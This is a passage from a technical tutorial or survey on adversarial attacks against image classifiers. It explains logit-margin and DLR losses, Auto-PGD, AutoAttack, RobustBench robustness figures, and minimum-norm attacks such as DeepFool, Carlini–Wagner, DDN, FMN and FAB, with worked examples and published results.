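The gradient of the logit margin loss is the logit gradient of the highest-scoring wrong class minus that of the true class, and it is not multiplied by a probability that could shrink it. In the three-pixel example, the gradient is (−2, +1, −0.5) for every image, so the attack works from the first step.

Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies the margin loss and its gradient by ten. Sign steps ignore that factor, but an extreme rescaling could still push the numbers outside the range a computer can store. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin by another difference of logits:

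DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) is the largest logit and z_(3) the third largest. Suppose the logits are (12, 9, 4, 1) and the true class comes first:

| Quantity | Logits divided by 10 | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.93 | 0.049 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 − p_y | 0.60 | 0.048 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Margin loss | −0.3 | −3 | −30 |
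| DLR loss | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 |

Adding a constant to every logit changes none of the three losses. Only DLR also keeps its value under rescaling.

While the label is correct, DLR lies between −1 and 0. It rises towards 0 as the runner-up's logit approaches that of the true class, and it is higher when the third-highest logit is much lower. The denominator uses the third logit because dividing by the gap between the top two would give −1 for every correctly classified image. DLR therefore needs at least three classes and does not apply to the three-pixel classifier. The targeted version replaces the runner-up with the target class and z_(3) with the average of the third and fourth logits, so it needs at least four classes.

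### Carlini and Wagner's comparison

The preference for logits goes back to Carlini and Wagner, who compared seven objectives in a minimum-norm attack. They minimised the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times the objective. They ran targeted L2 attacks on 1,000 random MNIST cases, searching for the best c in 20 rounds of up to 10,000 optimiser steps each. They also compared three ways of keeping pixels in range, which generally mattered less than the objective. These are the results for the method they went on to use, with distances averaged over successful attacks only:

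| Objective | Random target: mean L2 | Success | Hardest target: mean L2 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 | 100% |
| Margin between probabilities | 3.22 | 44% | 2.93 | 18% |
| Smoothed margin between probabilities | 3.47 | 44% | 3.09 | 17% |
| Shortfall of target probability from 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% | 3.55 | 24% |
| Logarithm of target probability | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 | 100% |
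| Margin between logits | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 | 100% |
| Smoothed margin between logits | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 | 100% |

(The printed formula for the fifth objective takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so it presumably contains a misprint.)

Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven objectives they compared, which is true among the four that always succeeded. For random targets, its perturbations were 25% larger than those from the logit margin. The three objectives built on plain probabilities failed on about half of the random targets and on most of the hardest ones. Their average perturbations are small because the averages include only the easier cases, where the attacks succeeded.

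This happens because cross-entropy's gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is far too large later, when the loss outweighs the term that keeps the perturbation small. PGD has no such constant, so fixed-budget attacks avoid this problem, but they still have the rounding problem.

### Auto-PGD

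A fixed step size takes no account of how many steps remain or whether the loss is still rising. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step during the run and leaves only the number of steps to the user. Each iteration computes an ordinary PGD step and then blends it with the previous move:

```
u    ← P(x_k + η · sign(g))
x_k+1 ← P(x_k + 0.75 (u − x_k) + 0.25 (x_k − x_k−1))
```

P projects onto the budget and the pixel range, and g is the gradient at x_k. The second line adds momentum, which damps sudden reversals. The first iteration has no previous move, so it takes the ordinary step without momentum.

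The step size η starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole box. APGD reconsiders it at fixed checkpoints, the first after 22% of the run. The next interval is 19% of the run, and each one after that is three percentage points shorter, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves η at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

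- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left η unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving η, APGD continues from the point with the highest loss so far. The run therefore explores the box early and refines the best point later. If APGD halves η at every checkpoint in a 100-step run, the last step size is ε/128.

For example, on the bent three-pixel classifier, where BIM alternated between b = 132 and b = 136, APGD with ε = 16 starts with a step of 32 levels. With the margin loss, its first step lands on (112, 144, 112), where the score is 7.6. Pixels a and c then stay at 112 while b moves to 124, 134 and 120, giving scores of 3.6, −4.4 and 12.4. The third step changes the label, but b keeps swinging. At step 22, only 12 of the steps have raised the loss, so APGD halves the step to 16 levels and returns to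 b = 134. After later halvings, it closes in on b = 133, where the score reaches its minimum of −4.5.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with fixed-step PGD on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. They ran PGD with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, and gave every version the same number of steps. APGD beat the best of these six versions on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. The average robust accuracies were:

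| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by four to five and a half points, while replacing the fixed step size lowered it by one or two. The margin loss and DLR were close on average, but on individual networks the margin loss was up to 21 points worse and never more than five points better. The choice of loss made little difference for networks trained against L2 attacks.

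APGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on networks where a step of 2ε worked best. Each step then crosses the entire box, so PGD becomes something like a random search guided by gradients. Croce and Hein took this as a sign that these defences had made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps.

### AutoAttack

No single loss or search method was best on every network. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of the four changes its label:

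- APGD with cross-entropy, in one untargeted run of 100 steps. It was the strongest member against most classifiers with random components.
- APGD with targeted DLR, in nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. It was usually the strongest member on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, in nine targeted runs. It uses gradients of the logits and can work where the loss gradient misleads APGD.
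- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's outputs, with 5,000 queries. It can succeed when gradients are useless, and it was the strongest member on MNIST.

The two APGD members together compute 1,000 gradients per image. Targeting different classes is an alternative to random restarts, and it worked better on colour images. Targeted APGD lowered robust accuracy more than untargeted APGD with five restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In one case, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, because the targeted attack used nine runs and the untargeted attack used five. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually stronger.

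Croce and Hein then used AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent defence papers, 43 trained for L∞ robustness and six for L2. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, by more than ten points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original evaluation, which used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

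These five networks show what the members add. All figures are accuracies in percent:

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Control of level sets, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
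| Alternative training loss, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| PGD training, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

Croce and Hein rescaled the logits of the level-set defence. On the k-winners-take-all network, whose output jumps as the pixels change, FAB found no adversarial examples and Square Attack was the strongest attack in the ensemble. Across the 49 networks, targeted DLR was always less than 12 points behind the best attack. Cross-entropy fell behind by up to 89 points, Square Attack by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59.

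Accuracy under AutoAttack was also lower than reported in all nine tests of classifiers with random components, by more than ten points in seven of them. For these classifiers, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random change in the output can restore the correct label.

### Attempts to improve on AutoAttack

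An attacker can switch losses during one run instead of running a separate attack with each loss. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on 25 networks trained for L∞ robustness: 15 for CIFAR-10, six for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. Alternating losses beat PGD with any single loss on all 25. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that switching makes the search visit more distant points. On CIFAR-10, with 100 steps and no restarts, alternating also beat each of the three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. Their combined result is harder to beat than any one of them, though, because different attacks succeed on different images.

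Other researchers changed the margin loss. As Antoniou and colleagues describe, the MD attack addresses cases where one of the two logits in the margin has a much larger gradient and alone determines the search direction. It uses only one of the logits for the first half of the run, then both, and swaps the starting logit at the next restart. GAMA-PGD adds a term for the difference between the clean and adversarial logits and gradually reduces that term's weight to zero during the run. In most cases, alternating losses had a higher success rate than either attack.

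Attacks stronger than AutoAttack barely lower the measured robust accuracy of ordinary adversarially trained networks. RobustBench lists AutoAttack's result for each network alongside the lowest robust accuracy from any attack. For 11 CIFAR-10 entries, adding a multi-targeted attack lowered robust accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 points. On the leading CIFAR-100 entry, a later attack, MALT, lowered it from 42.67% to 42.66%. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found that FAB and Square Attack added nothing to AutoAttack's two APGD attacks on its networks.

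Changing the attack can lower measured robust accuracy more when a network has unusual components. For the k-winners-take-all network, RobustBench reports a robust accuracy of 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack, compared with 18.50% under standard AutoAttack. For a network with a neural differential-equation block, adversarial examples built on the network it came from lowered robust accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. RobustBench excludes classifiers that have mostly zero gradients, random components or an internal optimisation loop, because these features often hinder gradient attacks without making the classifier much more robust.

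### The best robust accuracies in 2026

The highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255 is 75.28%, from a WideResNet-94-16 with an added operator called MeanSparse. An APGD attack that replaces the operator's gradient with a more useful approximation lowers this to 73.10%. The same network without MeanSparse scores 73.71% and ranks first on RobustBench. Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse seems to add 1.57 points of robustness, but under the adapted attack the modified network scores slightly below the original.

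According to Bunzel, the highest AutoAttack robust accuracy on RobustBench for ImageNet at L∞ 4/255 was 62.12% as of July 2026. That network also uses MeanSparse, and adapted attacks lowered the CIFAR results of three MeanSparse networks by two to three points, so 62.12% may be too high. Both leading entries date from 2024, and the leaderboard has no newer networks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) reported 71.0% L∞ robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a one-billion-parameter ImageNet model trained on a billion images. If that figure is for the usual budget of 4/255, it is almost nine points above the leaderboard's best.

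### Settings in practice

After fixing the norm, the budget and the pixel scale, an attacker should choose a loss based on logits. The margin loss works for any number of classes, and DLR is safer when the scale of the logits is unknown. APGD with 100 steps is a sensible default for the search. If only plain PGD is available, the attacker can use momentum and a step of ε/4, the combination that most often did best in Croce and Hein's comparison.

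Varying the loss or the target class is usually a better use of computation than running the attack for longer. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports typical results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. PGD left 52.70% of images correctly classified after 20 steps and 51.07% after 100. An attack with the margin loss left 52.22% after 30 steps, but only 49.73% of images were correctly classified under all the simple attacks. AutoAttack left 48.10%.

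Networks trained with one-step methods can show a wider gap between their accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports one such network with 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Using PGD alone would have overstated its robustness by almost nine percentage points.

Random restarts can come after these changes because their benefit varies so much between networks. If attacks with different losses and a gradient-free attack have been run, and the gradient attacks agree to within about a point, more steps and restarts will probably gain only a few hundredths or tenths of a point. If the results differ by tens of points, as they do for three of the networks in the AutoAttack table, the attacker should keep changing the method, and long runs of the best attack may still help.

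The choice of test images can matter more than those last refinements. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images and left out FAB, and its accuracies were about half a percentage point above RobustBench's. On a random sample of 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so detecting small differences between networks requires the full test set.

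## Finding the smallest perturbation: DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and faster methods

Finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label is harder than raising the loss within a budget. An attack can enforce a budget by projection because there is a simple formula for the nearest point in a box or a ball, but there is no such formula for the nearest image that a deep network labels differently.

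### The penalty method

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the requirement that the label change with a penalty. For a target label t, their 2013 attack solves

minimise c‖δ‖₂ + L(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

The solver is a version of L-BFGS that accepts limits on each variable. The constant c sets how heavily distance is penalized. If c is too high, the image hardly moves and keeps its label, and if c is too low, the image moves further than it needs to. The attack therefore solves the problem repeatedly with different values of c. Because c multiplies the distance, the closest adversarial example comes from the largest c that still produces the target label, although Szegedy and colleagues describe the search as one for the smallest c that works. The method would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but for a deep network it gives an approximation.

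They used it to compare linear classifiers trained on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With the weakest penalty, a root-mean-square change of 0.062 was enough to make the classifier wrong on every training image. With the strongest penalty, the required change rose to 0.14, but the test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%. Multiplying the two changes by √784 = 28 gives L2 distances of about 1.7 and 3.9.

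### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, avoided the penalty by starting from a case with an exact answer. If a two-class classifier has a linear score s(x) = w·x + b, its decision boundary is the plane where s = 0. To reach it, a perturbation has to satisfy w·δ = −s(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, so δ has to be at least |s(x)|/‖w‖₂ long. A perturbation of exactly that length works if it is parallel to w:

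δ = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

In the three-pixel example, s = 38 and ‖w‖₂² = 5.25, so δ is −7.24 times (2, −1, 0.5), or about (−14.48, +7.24, −3.62). Its length is 38/2.29 ≈ 16.6 levels, and no shorter perturbation reaches the boundary. The perturbed image lies on the boundary, where s = 0 and the label is still correct. DeepFool therefore multiplies its final perturbation by 1.02, and this 2% overshoot gives about (−14.77, +7.38, −3.69), with a length of 16.9 and a score of −0.76.

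For a nonlinear score, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient at the current point, moves to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With two classes, this is a form of Newton's method for finding a root. On the bent classifier, which adds 0.1(b − 128)² to the score, the first step is the same as before, but the extra term leaves the score at 5.2. The second step brings the perturbation to (−16.83, +6.71, −4.21) and the score to 0.03, and the third brings the score almost to zero.

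The total length is then 18.6, whereas the shortest perturbation that reaches the bent boundary is about (−16.87, +3.14, −4.22), with a length of 17.7. DeepFool's perturbation is 5% longer because each step takes the shortest route from the current point, not from the original image. The first step brightened b by seven levels, and the later steps barely reversed that increase, although most of it was no longer needed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and does not always find the smallest perturbation.

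With more than two classes, there is a boundary between the current label y and each other class k. DeepFool estimates the distance to each one as

d_k = |z_k − z_y| / ‖∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y‖₂

and moves towards the closest. This need not be the boundary with the runner-up class. If one class trails by 4 logits and its gradient difference has length 1, its boundary is 4 units away. A class that trails by 6 logits with a gradient difference of length 3 is only 2 units away. Every step needs the gradients of all the logits, which becomes expensive with 1,000 classes.

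For L∞, the distance formula divides by the L1 norm of the gradient difference, and every pixel moves by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient difference at that pixel. In the linear three-pixel example, the distance is 38/3.5 ≈ 10.86 levels per pixel, which is why an FGSM budget of 11 was enough.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with L-BFGS and FGSM on six networks. They divided each perturbation's L2 norm by that of the image and averaged over the test set, or over the validation set for ImageNet:

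| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM | DeepFool, time per image | L-BFGS, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.11 s | over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.05 s | over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 | 1.1 s | over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 | 0.22 s | over 7 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | – | 0.035 | 0.51 s | – |
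| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 | 0.80 s | – |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. Its perturbations were only slightly smaller than those of L-BFGS, so its main advantage was speed.

The L2 comparison with FGSM overstates DeepFool's advantage. FGSM is designed for L∞, and it used the same ε for every image, the smallest that caused 90% of them to be misclassified, so it perturbed most images more than necessary. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured L∞ instead, FGSM's perturbations on the four smaller networks were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's, compared with three and a half to five times under L2.

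They also showed that an inaccurate estimate of robustness can mislead. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples and tracked its robustness with both methods. The FGSM estimates overstated the effect of the extra training and did not show a loss of robustness after the first pass through the data.

### The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method in 2016 and changed nearly every part of it. Their attack is targeted, and c now multiplies the loss instead of the distance:

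minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(v) + 1)

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

The optimiser changes v, which has one entry for each pixel value. Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1 and the attack can use any ordinary optimiser without clipping. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable. Gradient descent with and without momentum gave equally good results but took much longer.

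Carlini and Wagner also tried two ways of clipping. Clipping the image after each step interferes with optimisers that use information from earlier steps, such as momentum methods. Clipping inside the objective can leave a pixel stuck outside its range, where its gradient is zero. The change of variables avoids both problems, but nearly black or white pixels change slowly because the derivative of x′ with respect to v, 2x′(1 − x′), falls from 0.5 at mid-grey to about 0.02 at x′ = 0.99. In their MNIST tests with random targets, clipping after each step gave an average L2 norm of 3.41, slightly smaller than the 3.47 from the change of variables.

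The function f is the logit-margin loss adapted to a target. With κ = 0, it is positive until the target has the largest logit and zero after that. A more confident mistake then doesn't lower the objective, so the optimiser can lower it only by reducing the distance.

For the three-pixel classifier with distances in levels, the attack minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(s, 0). When c is below about 14.5, the best perturbation is −c/2 times (2, −1, 0.5). With c = 10, that is (−10, +5, −2.5), which leaves the score at 11.75, so the attack fails. Every c above about 14.5 gives DeepFool's perturbation before the overshoot is applied, because max(s, 0) is zero past the boundary and moving further only increases ‖δ‖₂².

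In a deep network, too large a c can leave the optimiser far from the closest adversarial example. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the perturbations were larger.

The attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest c that works. Carlini and Wagner found that the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance obtained with the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. To avoid poor local minima, the attack can also start from several random points that are no further from the original image than the best adversarial example found so far.

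### What κ adds

The setting κ is the lead, in logits, that the attack tries to give the target class over every other class. A larger κ requires a larger perturbation. In the three-pixel example, the score has to fall to −κ, so the shortest perturbation is (38 + κ)/2.29 levels long. That is 16.6 levels for κ = 0, 20.9 for κ = 10 and 25.3 for κ = 20.

The lead protects the adversarial example against small changes in the image or the network. Carlini and Wagner tested this by training two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacking one and running the resulting examples through the other. The share of examples that also misled the second network rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then stayed near 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, a training method meant to resist attacks, κ had to reach 40.

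These κ values can't be reused on another network without checking the scale of its logits. If its logits are ten times as large and its predictions are the same, κ = 20 requires a lead only a tenth as large relative to the logits.

### The L∞ version and the measured distances

Replacing the L2 norm with L∞ in the penalty works badly, because the L∞ norm depends only on the largest change. A gradient step reduces that change while another grows past it, and the optimiser goes back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change larger than a threshold τ:

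minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

(The published formula has δᵢ without the absolute value, which would leave large negative changes unpenalised.) The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds a solution with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can't keep all the changes below τ. The constant c starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds.

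Carlini and Wagner tested both attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset, using small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and Inception v3 for ImageNet. For comparison, they ran their own versions of DeepFool and of BIM with a search for the smallest successful budget. These are the average distances on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Images and target | Carlini–Wagner L2 | DeepFool, L2 | Carlini–Wagner L∞ | BIM, L∞ |
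|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest target | 1.36 | 2.11 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| MNIST, random target | 1.76 | – | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| MNIST, hardest target | 2.60 | – | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest target | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10, random target | 0.33 | – | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest target | 0.51 | – | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
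| ImageNet, random target | 0.96 | – | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet, hardest of 100 targets | 2.22 | – | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Every attack succeeded on every image, except that BIM failed on 1% of the random ImageNet targets and 2% of the hardest ones. The random-target L2 distance for MNIST is about half the distance in the comparison of objectives, so the two sets of distances should not be mixed.

Under L∞, the new attack was only slightly better than BIM on the two smaller datasets, and BIM did better on the easiest CIFAR-10 targets. Carlini and Wagner write that changing only the lowest bit of each ImageNet pixel can produce any desired label. That would be a change of one level out of 255, or an L∞ distance of about 0.004, but the average distances for random and hardest targets were about 1.5 and 2.6 levels.

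A later comparison did not reproduce the large L2 gap between Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), using the same network designs but a different implementation of DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 0.180 for DeepFool and 0.154 for Carlini–Wagner, so the ratio fell from five to less than 1.2. On ImageNet, DeepFool's average was smaller. Differences between implementations probably explain much of the change, though Rony and colleagues also trained their own MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

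### DDN: a sphere that grows and shrinks

The search over c makes the Carlini–Wagner attack slow. Rony and colleagues found that the best c for individual MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so no fixed value can replace the search. Their decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) has no penalty at all. It keeps the perturbation on a sphere around the original image and changes the sphere's radius after each step:

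```
δ ← 0,  ε ← 1

repeat K times:
    g ← ∇ₓL(x + δ, y)
    if x + δ is adversarial:  ε ← (1 − γ) ε
    otherwise:                ε ← (1 + γ) ε
    δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂                 step
    δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂                     move to the sphere
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x            keep in pixel range

return the closest adversarial image seen
```

In DDN, the gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation, while the predicted label determines its length. DDN rescales every gradient to the same length, so it avoids the problem that cross-entropy causes in penalty methods.

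The radius changes by γ = 5% per step. Once the best direction is settled, the attack alternates between success and failure, and each pair of steps multiplies the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. In the linear three-pixel example, a sphere of radius 16 is too small, so the next radius is 16.8, which succeeds. The following radii are 15.96, 16.758, 15.92 and 16.716. The successful radii keep shrinking by 0.25% each time until one reaches 16.591, just above the true minimum of 16.585.

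Rony and colleagues chose to shrink the radius by 5% at a time so that 100 reductions could take it from 1 to about 1.5/255. A 100-step attack can then find a change as small as one level in one pixel value. The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run.

They ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. The Carlini–Wagner attack used nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps, and the times are for all 1,000 images on one graphics card:

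| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean L2 | Median L2 | Gradients per image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 1.396 | 1.412 | 54,007 | 857 s |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.969 | 2.291 | 98 | – |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 1.456 | 1.451 | 100 | 1.5 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.154 | 0.145 | 36,009 | 1,793 s |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.180 | 0.150 | 25 | – |
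| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 0.150 | 0.133 | 100 | 4.7 s |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.469 | 0.398 | 21,309 | 127,756 s |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.380 | 0.266 | 41 | – |
| ImageNet | DDN, 100 steps | 99.6% | 0.383 | 0.323 | 100 | 594 s |

On ImageNet, DDN took ten minutes and Carlini–Wagner took more than 35 hours, yet DDN's perturbations were smaller. Running DDN for 1,000 steps reduced its average distance by only 2% to 6%. When Rony and colleagues limited the Carlini–Wagner attack to 100 steps in total, it always did worse than DDN, even after they tuned its settings for each dataset.

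DeepFool's median on ImageNet is low partly because it did not have to round its images to 256 levels, as DDN did at every step. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.27, spread evenly over an Inception v3 input, would change each value by only 0.13 of a level, and rounding would remove it.

DeepFool was much less accurate on networks trained to resist attacks. On the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, DeepFool's successful perturbations had an average L2 norm of 4.96, compared with 1.84 for DDN and 2.08 for Carlini–Wagner. An evaluator using only DeepFool would have measured a robust accuracy of 93.1% at an L2 budget of 1.5. The figure was 69.9% with DDN and 67.3% with the smallest perturbation from all three attacks.

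DDN is also fast enough for adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network that Rony and colleagues trained on DDN examples kept 67.6% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 56.1% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Mądry and colleagues trained theirs on L∞ attacks, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### FMN: a budget that adapts

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor et al., 2021) extended this idea to other norms. DDN always rescales the perturbation to have norm exactly ε, which restricts the search too much under some norms, especially those that favour sparse changes. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) treats ε as an upper limit instead. It takes a gradient step on the logit margin and then, like PGD, projects the perturbation back only if its norm exceeds ε.

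Until FMN finds an adversarial example, it sets the budget using DeepFool's distance formula:

ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + margin / ‖∇ₓ margin‖_q

The norm in the denominator is L2 for an L2 attack and L1 for an L∞ attack. In the linear three-pixel example, the first estimates, 16.6 for L2 and 10.86 for L∞, are the exact minimum distances. After the first success, FMN shrinks ε by a percentage whenever the current image is adversarial and increases it otherwise. This percentage starts at 5% or 30% and falls to 0.01% by the end, so the oscillation around the boundary dies down. DDN keeps its percentage at 5%, so its oscillation continues.

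Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with other minimum-norm attacks on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, allowing about 1,000 queries per run. These are the median L2 distances on two PGD-trained networks by Mądry and colleagues, first with the best settings for each image and then with the same settings for every image:

| Attack | MNIST, settings per image | MNIST, same settings | CIFAR-10, settings per image | CIFAR-10, same settings |
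|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.22 | 5.15 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| DDN | 1.71 | 2.01 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| FAB | 1.36 | 1.59 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| FMN | 1.23 | 1.42 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

FMN clearly leads on MNIST, but its lead on CIFAR-10 is small and disappears when all images share the same settings. On another robust MNIST network, DDN's median perturbation was smaller than FMN's (0.79 versus 0.94) with settings chosen per image. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the clean images hindered FMN on this network. They conclude that FMN only matches the best existing attacks for L2 and L∞, and that its larger gains are in sparse perturbations.

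The Carlini–Wagner attack depends heavily on long runs. On MNIST, with 250 steps per value of c instead of 10,000, it found perturbations more than three times as large as FMN's.

### FAB: a pull back towards the original

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), one of the four members of AutoAttack, corrects DeepFool's tendency to drift. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, keep DeepFool's linear approximation of the boundary at the current point x_k. They then compute two shortest moves to that plane, d_k from the current point and d₀ from the original image x. The next point is a weighted average of the two destinations:

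x_k+1 = (1 − α)(x_k + η d_k) + α(x + η d₀)

The weight α is ‖d_k‖/(‖d_k‖ + ‖d₀‖), up to a maximum of 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It is small when the current point is close to the boundary, since the approximation is reliable there and the original image is far away. The factor η = 1.05 carries each move slightly past the plane, like DeepFool's overshoot. Whenever the new point is adversarial, FAB records it and multiplies the perturbation by 0.9, so the next step starts closer to the original image, usually on the correct side of the boundary.

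On the bent three-pixel classifier, FAB changes the label at its second step with a perturbation 18.3 levels long. The third and fourth steps shorten it to 18.0 and 17.9. DeepFool's perturbation is 18.6 levels long, and the shortest that changes the label is 17.7. Most of the gain comes from pixel b, whose change falls from +7.6 after the first step to +4.2 after the fourth.

FAB also finds the shortest move within the pixel range, whereas DeepFool ignores the range and clips afterwards. At the end, FAB searches three times for a closer adversarial example on the line between its best result and the original image. It can also restart from random points near the original. Croce and Hein added these features to DeepFool one at a time on an adversarially trained MNIST network, and each one improved the results.

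FAB uses only the ratio between logit differences and their gradients, so multiplying all the logits by a constant does not affect the attack. On the CIFAR-10 defence with an alternative training loss, PGD with cross-entropy needed rescaled logits and a better step size to lower accuracy to 2.5%, while FAB lowered it to 0.3% without either adjustment.

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets per norm. Under L2, average robust accuracy was 35.6% with 100 restarts of FAB, 44.9% with 100 restarts of PGD, 45.1% with Carlini–Wagner and 56.1% with DeepFool. Under L∞, FAB and PGD were almost equal, at 45.5% and 46.1%. PGD did slightly better under both norms on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

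PGD took 31,900 seconds to test 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at all five perturbation budgets, while FAB took 12,093 seconds with 100 restarts. Using ten restarts reduced FAB's time to 1,209 seconds and raised the measured average robust accuracy by less than one percentage point under either norm.

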